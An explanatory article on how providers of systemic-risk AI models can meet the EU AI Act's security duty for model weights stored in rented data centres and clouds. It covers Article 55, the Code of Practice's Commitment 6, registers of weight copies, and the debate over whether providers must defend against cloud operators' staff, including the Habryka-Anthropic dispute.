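# Securing Rented Data Centres and Clouds Under the EU AI Act's Rules for Systemic-Risk Models

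## What the AI Act requires when the provider rents its computers

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

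Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers (statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Companies new to the field seldom own data centres, so unless the European Commission changes the threshold, many of the providers covered by these rules will probably rent their computers.

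### Weights, and the computers that hold them

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The code of practice calls them parameters. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable processors can run the model without the provider's help or the cost of training it.

Theft also removes most of the model's safeguards. Providers filter what users type and what the model returns, train the model to refuse certain requests, and restrict some functions to vetted users. The filters and restrictions run on the provider's servers, outside the weights, so a thief who runs the copy elsewhere leaves them off. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken them. Losing these safeguards matters most for the dangers that the code requires every signatory to assess. CSET (2025),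 a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The provider cannot recall the stolen copy by withdrawing its product from the market.

Training a model of this size takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months, in buildings with a very large electricity supply. Serving the model to users takes more processors, often in several countries. Building all this is slow and expensive, so many providers rent it from cloud companies. The company that runs the cloud, cluster or data centre is the operator. Its staff control who enters the building, maintain the machines and replace failed drives, including those that hold the provider's most valuable files.

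### The duty in the Act

In CSET's summary, Article 55(1) of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure the model's cyber and physical security. The security duty, in Article 55(1)(d), requires providers to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not distinguish between infrastructure that the provider owns and infrastructure that it rents.

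Recitals in an EU law give the reasons for its articles and help courts interpret them, but create no duties of their own. Recital 115 of the AI Act covers accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It lists model weights, algorithms, data sets and servers among the things to secure, and "cyber and physical access controls" among the means.

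In a leased hall, the operator owns both the servers and the doors, but the recital doesn't make protection depend on who owns them. The grammar also supports this reading. In the phrase "the model and its physical infrastructure", "its" refers to the model, so the infrastructure to be protected is whatever the model runs on.

The words "if appropriate", which come straight after the recital's mention of physical infrastructure, give a provider only a weak argument that it need not guard a building where it just rents space. The recital ends by tying the measures to the circumstances and the risks involved, and renting does not reduce the risk, because it adds the operator's staff to the people who can reach the machines. A recital also cannot take away what an article requires.

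### What is binding and what is voluntary

The Act binds every provider of a systemic-risk model, whatever else the provider signs. It gives little detail on how to comply, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies it. Below, "the Code" means that document's Safety and Security chapter, which deals with Article 55.

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories listed on that page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code explains that a provider that does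 not sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and demonstrate compliance by other means. Article 56, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the Union through an implementing act, but the Commission's own page still describes the Code as voluntary.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also among the largest cloud operators. Their signatures cover only the models they provide themselves, not the servers they lease to other providers, so a provider that rents those servers cannot cite the signatures as evidence that its own model is secure.

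A harmonised standard would give a provider stronger legal protection than the Code. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this "presumption of conformity" as unique to harmonised standards. CSET attributed it to the Code as well, but the Commission is the better authority. Signatories to the Code have an accepted way to show compliance, but the burden of proof does not shift to the authority.

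As of late 2026, no harmonised standard covers systemic-risk models. Article 40 of the Act allows for one, since its text includes general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The standards being developed under Commission request M/593 concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, as the Commission's FAQ confirms. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for these standards. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first to reach the Official Journal, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems.

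The Commission had not yet drafted a request for standards on general-purpose models, according to a Future of Life Institute page that was still current in May 2026. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* explains that the Commission wants to test the Code first. No later request has come to light, though the position at the end of the year is unconfirmed. A provider therefore cannot establish compliance just by choosing an operator with the right certificate. Certificates under international standards can still serve as evidence, because the Code allows signatories to rely on such standards as far as they cover its provisions.

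### Commitment 6 of the Code

Commitment 6 makes Article 55(1)(d) concrete enough for a company to plan around. Signatories commit to an adequate level of cybersecurity protection, so that the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. Each signatory must set its own criteria for "acceptable" in advance.

The Code's wording is a little looser than the recital's. Signatories protect "their models and their physical infrastructure", and a narrow reader could take the second "their" to mean only infrastructure the signatory owns. That reading fits poorly with the Code's rule of interpretation, which requires signatories to read every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It would also make the Code a poor way to show compliance with an article that covers leased buildings.

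Under the Code, signatories commit to protecting a model throughout its lifecycle, including development before it reaches the market. The commitment therefore covers a half-trained model on a rented cluster, although signatories may introduce their measures in stages as the model's capabilities grow. The commitment ends when the weights become publicly available for download or when the signatory has securely deleted them. Ending a lease does not end the commitment, so a provider that leaves a data centre has to make sure that no readable copy remains on a drive or in a backup. The provider often relies on the operator's assurance that none does.

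Oddly, the wording about publication does not specify who must publish the weights. The commitment therefore appears to end if a thief posts them for anyone to download, though by then there is little left to protect. The provider must go on guarding the copies it still has if the thief keeps the stolen copy private.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than a free download. A model that needs full protection this year may need none next year if another company releases the weights of a better one.

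This commitment in the Code does not specify how to compare two models. A model can be weaker than a downloadable one at most tasks but stronger at finding software vulnerabilities, and a provider that looked only at an average score would then drop its protection where theft would do the most harm. It is safer to compare the models on each capability that bears on systemic risk. The exemption does not appear in Article 55(1)(d) or recital 115, so a provider outside the Code would have to argue that a low level of protection is "adequate" for a model of that kind.

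Measure 6.2 requires signatories to implement appropriate security measures, including those in Appendix 4, the Code's list of security objectives and measures. Together, the measures must meet the signatory's Security Goal, its statement of which attackers it means to stop. The most useful provision for a tenant allows signatories to depart from a listed measure for reasons such as their "organisational context and digital infrastructure". Renting fits that description well, because a tenant often cannot install its own locks, cameras or guards.

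A signatory that departs in this way must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its Model Report, the document that describes the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers). For example, if the objective is to keep unauthorised people away from the weights and the operator refuses to let the provider control entry to the hall, the provider might encrypt the weights so that an intruder cannot read them. The provider may not simply record the operator's refusal and leave the gap open. If no alternative achieves the objective at that site, Measure 6.2 offers no further relief, and the provider has to change the terms of the lease or keep the model somewhere else.

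### When the operator fails

Some lapses will happen despite a provider's care. Whether the provider has then breached its obligation depends largely on what it means to "ensure an adequate level" of protection. Lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which a party breaks if the required state of affairs does not exist, from obligations of means, which it breaks only if it failed to take suitable steps.

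A careful provider might choose an operator with a good record and read an auditor's report before moving its model in. The lease might require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server cabinet, and require the operator to shred failed drives on site. Eight months later, the operator could be short of staff, with technicians working alone and failed drives going to an outside repair firm, without the provider knowing.

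Under an obligation of means, a provider that does not know protection at the site has lapsed is probably still in compliance. Suitable steps include checking periodically, so its defence weakens the longer it goes without a check, and fails if it learns of the lapse and does nothing. Under an obligation of result, the provider has been in breach since protection fell below an adequate level, even if nobody ever steals anything. It may be able to claim damages from the operator, but that does not restore compliance with the Act.

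If the provider had encrypted everything on those drives and kept the keys elsewhere, the repair firm would still receive the drives but could not read them. As far as the drives are concerned, the model would still have adequate protection, and the provider would comply under either kind of obligation. The provider would also comply if an attacker got in by a method that adequate protection would not have stopped. The Act requires a level of protection, and a theft does not by itself prove that the level was too low.

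EU law has settled methods for choosing between interpretations of a rule. Interpreters consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose. They also apply general principles such as proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, which concerns responsibilities inside the provider.

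Ordinarily, "ensure" suggests responsibility for an outcome, and "adequate" limits the outcome required. The surrounding text is mixed. Under Recital 115, the provider should report and correct serious incidents that occur "despite efforts" to prevent them. That supports leniency after an attack, though it does not obviously excuse a lapse in protection. Measure 6.2 of the Code refers to "appropriate" measures, which sounds like an obligation of means. But where the drafters wanted effort alone, they could write "best efforts", as they did for gathering information to forecast future capabilities, and Commitment 6 has no such phrase. The Code is only a guide here because it is voluntary and cannot change what the Act means.

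The purpose of Article 55 favours reading it as an obligation of result. The article puts no duty on the operator of a rented data centre, so if a provider could discharge its own duty by choosing the operator well and signing a good contract, nobody would answer under the article for a lapse there. A provider with its own data centre would have to answer for the same lapse by its own staff, so providers could lighten their duty by renting.

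The best argument against holding the provider in breach is proportionality, since it is harsh to penal
 a company for something it could not see. But the provider chose where to put the weights, and it could have encrypted them or kept them elsewhere. The AI Office can also consider the provider's diligence when deciding how to respond to a breach.

The Act therefore seems better interpreted as imposing an obligation of result, provided that the result is adequate protection and not the absence of any theft. This interpretation is not settled law, since the AI Office's enforcement powers over these providers date only from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A provider that wants to avoid becoming the test case should assume that any safeguard the operator controls may lapse without notice, and should back up the most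 important ones with safeguards of its own.

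## Listing where the model is stored and run, and who controls each site

A provider can back up an operator's safeguards only at the sites it knows about, so its first task is to list them. Appendix 4.2 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, begins by asking signatories to account for every stored copy of the weights in "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that hold one. It also asks them to encrypt stored weights, restrict building access to people who need it, inspect the sites, and raise an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. These measures do not protect a copy that an engineer left on a test server and forgot.

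The appendix covers "unreleased" weights. Since Commitment 6 applies until the weights are public, "unreleased" most naturally includes the weights of a model that people can use through a website but cannot download. Such a model stays on the register after its commercial launch.

The word "stored" is less clear. Read narrowly, it might exclude servers that answer users' questions, because they hold the weights in working memory, which empties when the power goes off. It is better to include these servers in the register and mark which hold a lasting copy. Many also keep a copy on a local drive so that they can restart quickly, and other parts of Appendix 4.2 cover temporary storage and use. A register without these servers would omit most of the places where an attacker could find the weights.

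### Why rented machines are harder to list

A provider can label every drive in its own data centre and record where it goes, but in a rented one it often sees only a volume, which is storage that the operator's software presents as a single disk. The software may spread the volume over many physical drives and keep duplicates in a second building. If a drive fails, the software rebuilds the contents on another, usually without notifying the provider. The provider then knows, for example, that its weights are in a certain volume in Ireland, but it cannot name the drives and may not know the building.

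One cluster name can also cover several sites. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for Anthropic, extends across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of its chips serve users, but Anthropic also used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose. Rainier therefore needs at least three rows in a register. Because some of its machines may hold a released model during the day and an unfinished one at night, the register also needs dates and times as well as addresses.

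Copies of the same model can also differ as files. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Providers often convert the weights to suit each kind of chip, or round the numbers to save memory. Files are commonly identified by a hash, a short code calculated from their contents, but any conversion changes the hash. The register has to link each converted version to the original, or a search for the original's hash will miss the others.

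### Who controls each part of a site

For each row, the provider needs to know who controls the building, the hardware, the host software, the encryption keys and the network. Host software is the layer that runs directly on a machine and, in a cloud, divides it among customers. The table shows who usually controls each of these in five arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Building | Hardware | Host software | Keys for stored weights | Network |
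|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre built for one provider | Developer or landlord | Operator, or a company that leases out chips | Operator or provider | Provider, if it encrypts the files itself | Usually the operator |
| Rented cluster | Operator or its landlord | Operator | Provider if it rents whole machines, otherwise the operator | Provider, if it encrypts the files itself | Operator |
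| Ordinary cloud region | Operator or its landlord | Operator | Operator, with the provider's software on top | Provider sets the rules, but the operator's key service often holds the keys | Operator, with settings that the provider chooses |
| Space leased from a landlord | Landlord | Provider or a chip lessor | Provider | Provider | Provider inside its space |
| Model-hosting platform | Operator or its landlord | Operator | Operator | Operator, unless the contract provides otherwise | Operator |

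Holding the encryption keys protects files on a drive. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and whoever controls the host software may be able to read them there.

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because it filed a prospectus for its stock market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). An earlier confidential version described a shift from relying only on clouds towards dedicated data centres and directly leased chips, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The shift gives Anthropic more control over some sites, but it must also deal with landlords and chip owners, which a cloud company would otherwise do.

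Several companies can be involved in a single site. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic announced data centres in Texas and New York, custom-built for it with the cloud company Fluidstack. One site that appears to serve Anthropic is Lake Mariner, at a former coal plant in Barker, New York. TeraWulf leases the site to Fluidstack. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack. The chips belong to another company, AI XPV Platform, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) describes Anthropic as their likely user.

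The public record is less clear about who runs the machines. Lockwood, an infrastructure specialist, believes that Fluidstack operates the chips, networks and storage while Anthropic runs its workloads on top, but he puts a question mark after the point about Fluidstack. Anthropic needs a definite answer for its register, and it needs to know who would take over the hall if Fluidstack failed. Google's guarantee of the rent doesn't by itself give Google's staff access to the site, but a default could change who runs it.

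A site in Louisiana has the same structure. According to Asianet Newsable, the landlord, Hut 8, is building a data centre there for Anthropic and has leased 245 megawatts of capacity to Fluidstack, again with Google's backing.

According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, two clusters that belong to SpaceX, and SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II. The operator of the building and the machines is therefore developing a rival model at one of the sites. Either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, although Tom's Hardware reports, citing a later Anthropic filing, that this right begins only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The register should include such dates because they set the deadline for deleting every copy.

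A provider sometimes signs a cloud contract before the site is known. Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda is worth about $41.3 billion, and either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a lease on the facility in time. Until Lambda secures the lease, Anthropic can name Lambda in its register but may have to leave the landlord and the building blank.

Anthropic has also leased about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky directly from TeraWulf for 20 years. The capacity is expected to start operating by late 2027, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. Leasing directly removes the cloud company from the chain, but the landlord still owns the building. The owner can also change. On the day it announced the Kentucky lease, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in a data centre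 in Abernathy, Texas, to its partner there, Fluidstack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A register that names only the original owner goes out of date when such a sale closes, even if no machines move.

**OpenAI and Mistral.** Less is public about these two companies' sites. CNA puts OpenAI's Stargate project at $500 billion and expects OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to share the cost, but this doesn't show who has access to the machines. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 was to build and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate. The announcement does not establish that any model weights are there yet. Once they are, OpenAI's register needs a row that names G42 for the building and the United Arab Emirates as the country whose authorities have power over it.

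Liberal.gr, citing *Forbes*, lists the French provider Mistral among Fluidstack's partners. Its report does not name a site, so the public cannot tell from it which country's law applies to Mistral's weights or whether a separate landlord owns the building.

Providers have security reasons not to disclose where a model is stored and run or who controls each site. In a comment thread with the forum writer Habryka, Anthropic's Jason Clinton wrote that the company's protections extend to its cloud environments but that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

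### When the operator sells the model

On a model-hosting platform, the operator sells its own customers access to the provider's model. Amazon Bedrock is the best documented of these platforms. In each AWS region that offers Bedrock, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per provider, which holds that provider's model. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and AWS's *Data protection* states that providers "don't have any access to those accounts". AWS repeats this in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

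The restriction protects AWS's customers by keeping their prompts from the provider. It also denies the provider access to the Bedrock logs, so the provider cannot check them for signs that someone has copied the weights.

According to AWS, after the provider delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software in the deployment accounts. AWS does not mention the weights in that description, but the model cannot run without them. The delivery may leave another copy. In an older description, quoted in an answer on the AWS re:Post question-and-answer forum, providers uploaded their models to an "escrow account" that Bedrock's inference account could call. Under either description, the provider should ask whether AWS keeps the delivered package and what happens to old versions.

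AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets rules for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, a group that includes some of the most capable models. It distinguishes four OpenAI models, including gpt-oss-120b, from the rest. OpenAI's register needs no row for gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI has published its weights. The closed models need rows, and only AWS can complete those for Bedrock.

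Anthropic also sells its models through AWS in a service that it operates itself. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* includes a table that lists Anthropic as the operator of that service and AWS as the operator of Bedrock. The list of sites can therefore have two very different rows for the same cloud company. The product's name doesn't show where the model runs either, because Anthropic might run it outside AWS for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026.

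Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options on Microsoft's Foundry platform, Azure (Microsoft's cloud) and "Anthropic infrastructure", and Anthropic operates the service in both. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure, so the Fable and Mythos models run solely on Anthropic's infrastructure. The phrase "Anthropic infrastructure" does not establish who owns the building, so a provider that copied it into its register would not have identified the landlord. Anthropic's AWS page, for example, uses "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" for a service that runs on AWS's machines.

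Google Cloud sells Claude and Mistral models as a managed service, and customers send requests through Google's endpoints. This arrangement does not show whether Anthropic or Mistral can enter the account where its model runs. Each provider needs a written answer from Google and should not assume that Google follows AWS's practice.

### An example register

Suppose a provider has a model called Heron, with 500 billion weights. At two bytes each, a full copy is one terabyte. The provider trained Heron on a cluster in Texas rented from a cloud company, which leases the building from a landlord. The provider now serves the model from its own account in an Irish cloud region and sells it through a second cloud company's hosting platform in Germany, the United States and Japan. A storage company in Switzerland keeps a backup.

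| Site | Known copies | What the provider's records show | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster, Texas | 10 saved versions | File names, hashes, dates, who opened them | Drives used, duplicates, failed drives, who can enter the building |
| Serving cloud, Ireland | 1 master copy and 30 working copies | Storage account, virtual servers, transfers, user permissions | Buildings, physical drives, hidden duplicates |
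| Hosting platform, three countries | 1 delivered package and at least 3 deployed copies | Delivery date, hash, regions on sale | Actual number of copies, devices, staff access, deletion of old versions |
| Backup, Switzerland | 1 encrypted copy | Hash, upload date, who holds the key | Drives and any duplicates |

The provider can fill in most of the Irish row because it runs the virtual servers and controls the storage account. For the hosting platform, it knows what it delivered and where customers can buy the model. The figure of three deployed copies is a minimum, one for each country, and a busy service probably has many more. Only the operator can give the real number, so the register should record it as the operator's dated statement, separate from facts the provider has checked.

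The provider may find an unlisted copy by comparing the register with other records. Every authorised copy outside Texas came from the master file in Ireland, so the storage log should show 32 full transfers: 30 to the provider's serving servers, one to the hosting platform and one to the backup company. The provider might instead find 33, with the extra transfer going to a virtual server that a test team set up in February and forgot to delete. Servers also fetch the file again when they restart, so the provider has to match each transfer to a machine, not just count transfers.

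Cloud companies sell tools that help with this. AWS recommends CloudTrail to record activity in a customer's account and Macie to find sensitive data in storage. A provider can use both in accounts it controls, but Macie may miss weights, because such scanners typically look for personal records and a weights file contains only unlabelled numbers. Searching for very large files may work better. Storage bills can also reveal extra copies. If the ten saved versions in Texas contain only weights, they take up ten terabytes, so a bill for eleven suggests that someone has kept an extra one.

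The Code's alert for copying to "unmanaged devices" helps less on rented machines, because the operator may move a volume to a new drive that is managed, but not by the provider. The provider could treat a device as managed only if it is in the provider's register or the operator has agreed to track it. The alert would then cover copying to any other device, but only where the provider's software can detect it.

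Some copies need not appear in the provider's log or on its bill. An operator's technician might duplicate a drive in Texas, or the storage software might send a second copy to another building. Encryption with a key kept elsewhere would make such a copy unreadable. That protection is not available on the hosting platform, where the operator needs readable weights to run the model, unless special hardware hides them. An extra copy there would be discovered only if the operator disclosed it, an inspector found it, or the model turned up somewhere it should not be.

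## Deciding which threats from operators and host states to defend against

A provider cannot protect every site on its register against every possible thief, so it has to choose which threats to defend against. Measure 6.1 of the Code requires signatories to record that choice in a Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors their security measures are meant to stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Signatories must also consider their models' current and expected capabilities.

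The Goal largely determines what security will cost, because the measures a provider adopts under Measure 6.2 have to meet it. The provider cannot name only weak attackers. The Goal must cover insiders and outsiders without state backing, since Measure 6.1 lists both, and the risk of theft must still be acceptable under Commitment 6. Measure 6.1 covers states only as "other expected threat actors", so the provider has to judge whether to expect them. That depends mostly on what the model can do. A foreign intelligence service would gain far more from a model that finds unknown flaws in software than from one that drafts emails.

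Measure 6.1 does not mention operators. A provider writing its first Goal can look at a sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The sample draws mainly on the Code, though METR warns that it may not follow the Code fully. The provider still has to decide how to classify the operator's staff.

### Technicians, executives, other tenants and guards

An insider is ordinarily someone an organisation has trusted with access. The operator's staff have access, but the operator granted it, and the provider may not know their names. The table lists suggested ways to treat four groups who are often near a rented machine.

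| Person | Usual access | Best treated as | What this costs the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's technician | Opens cabinets, replaces parts, sometimes administers the host software | Insider | The operator has to limit, record and vet the people involved |
| Operator's executive | Seldom touches a machine, but can give orders to those who do | Outsider with inside help | Safeguards have to work without the operator's cooperation |
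| Other tenant | Runs its own software on the same machines or network | Outsider | The provider rents whole machines, or trusts the operator's software to keep customers apart |
| Landlord's guard | Enters the building and perhaps the hall, but has no login | Insider for the building, outsider for the software | The operator has to pass requirements on to the landlord |

If the provider counts technicians as insiders, it needs the controls it would apply to its own staff, such as background checks and records of who opened which cabinet. The operator has to run these controls, and the provider has to trust the results. If the provider counts technicians as outsiders, its own protections must stop someone who has physical access to the machine and the tools to open it. Encryption protects weights stored on a drive, but not weights in the memory of an ordinary server. Leaving technicians out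 of the Goal altogether avoids this work, but if one of them stole the model, the provider would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it.

Executives are harder to defend against than other insiders because the staff who carry out the usual insider controls report to them. A rule that two technicians must be present does not help if their manager tells both of them to copy a drive, and the same manager may be able to alter the entry log. The Goal should therefore distinguish a technician acting alone from one acting on orders. A provider can reasonably promise to stop a technician acting alone at most well-run sites. To promise to stop one acting on orders, it needs either hardware that blocks the operator's access or a site where it controls the machines itself.

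### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's experience shows what happens when a provider does not say whether the operator's staff are among the attackers it must defend against. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set an "ASL-3 Security Standard" for models that could, among other things, significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. The standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers in scope included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, internal employees and "corporate espionage teams".

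In a footnote to the words "internal employees", Anthropic said it would guard against "basic" insiders but not against "sophisticated" ones or those working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as one who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision.

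In November 2025 Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasons as follows:

- The promise covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- All three companies hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres, judging by the cloud regions where they sell the model.
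- A senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to the machines, for example by altering entry logs or by rerouting a new server.
- A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

The argument about scope rests on a published text, but the last two steps rest on Habryka's judgement. He cited no theft or test at any of these companies. He thought the arrangement was not especially reckless, but objected that it did not match the policy.

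Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had made no exceptions to its ASL-3 requirements for partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update addressed the concern. A second commenter from Anthropic, whom Habryka calls Holden, said more directly that the threat Habryka described was out of scope.

**Who counts as an insider.** Habryka read "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic, which would make an espionage team at Amazon an outside attacker that Anthropic had promised to withstand. Holden read it to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The promise excludes sophisticated insiders, so it does not cover a cloud company's executives if they are sophisticated insiders on Holden's reading.

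The wording of version 2.2 mostly supports Habryka. The footnote depends on the phrase "internal employees". The changelog justifies the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which describes a company's own staff better than the workforce of three cloud operators. Habryka estimated that Holden's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, where most readers would have imagined 50 to 100. In Holden's favour, the footnote defines its two kinds of insider by their access and does not mention their employer.

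The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", so Anthropic could not treat a rented data centre as exempt. But this clause applied the whole standard there, including its exclusions, and therefore does not settle who counts as an insider.

Holden relied on the insider exclusion, but another exclusion arguably gave Anthropic a better defence. The policy left out about ten non-state actors with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using "0-days", flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Habryka objected that an operator's team would not need such an attack. But the exclusion depends on what an actor can do, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft surely have the skill. His stronger objection is that if those three qualify, so do many other organisations, and the list would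 be hard to keep to ten.

Under further questioning, Holden narrowed his position. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he did not know why the footnote referred to access to "systems". He considered attackers in scope to include partners' employees who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

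That concession matters more than the argument over dictionary definitions. Most technicians, and probably most executives, have no authorisation to access a customer's weights, so on Holden's final account the promise did cover them. The remaining factual question was whether they could get the weights anyway. Another commenter said that well-built clouds deny access even to their most privileged staff, and cited the design of AWS's servers. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist them. Outsiders could not check who was right because Clinton would not give details.

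Habryka guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak objected on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more value if caught than it could gain.

Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Anthropic's weights makes this 10% more likely, and the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If "10% more likely" means 10 percentage points, the theft adds about 3% to the company's value. At a 10% risk of getting caught, it would pay only if discovery cost the company less than 30% of its value. Hodak replied that this was not a business calculation, because the theft would be a felony and could send executives to prison. He put the chance that Microsoft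 had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case where executives under pressure had broken the law. Habryka's hypothetical still shows why the risk grows with the value of the models, and why an operator that trains a rival model has more reason to steal than one that only rents out machines.

### What Anthropic's later texts changed

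Holden said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the point, but Anthropic removed the passage instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, has no list of attackers in scope, no definition of an insider and no clause on third-party environments. It still commits Anthropic to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help produce known chemical or biological weapons. The old standard therefore still matters as a baseline, but the policy's main text no longer includes the sentences that defined its limits.

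Version 3.0 also recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Developers of models that could automate AI research should be able to contain malicious insiders, including the chief executive. They should also defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. If Google and Anthropic both joined, Anthropic could stop treating Google as a threat while Google hosted its model.

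A provider should be wary of copying that exemption into its Security Goal, because a safety regime might restrain a company's management without stopping a technician with debts from stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the exemption's wording.

Anthropic now sets out its legal commitments mainly in a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy and covers the protection of weights, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The framework addresses California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and "other regulatory requirements", while the policy remains voluntary. A Security Goal under the Code would therefore fit better in the framework.

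The reasoning behind the 2025 exclusion is also dated. Anthropic had argued that its main weapons scenario involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's refusals than from theft. Holden likewise said he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups. Neither argument fits cyberattacks well, because one capable state with one stolen copy could do great damage. A blog review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), identifies offensive cyber capability as the biggest driver of change in that report, including in its appendix on weight security. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk from this capability, so a provider with a strong cyber model cannot rely on the 2025 reasoning to leave the operator's staff out of its Goal.

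### How another provider's framework handles operators

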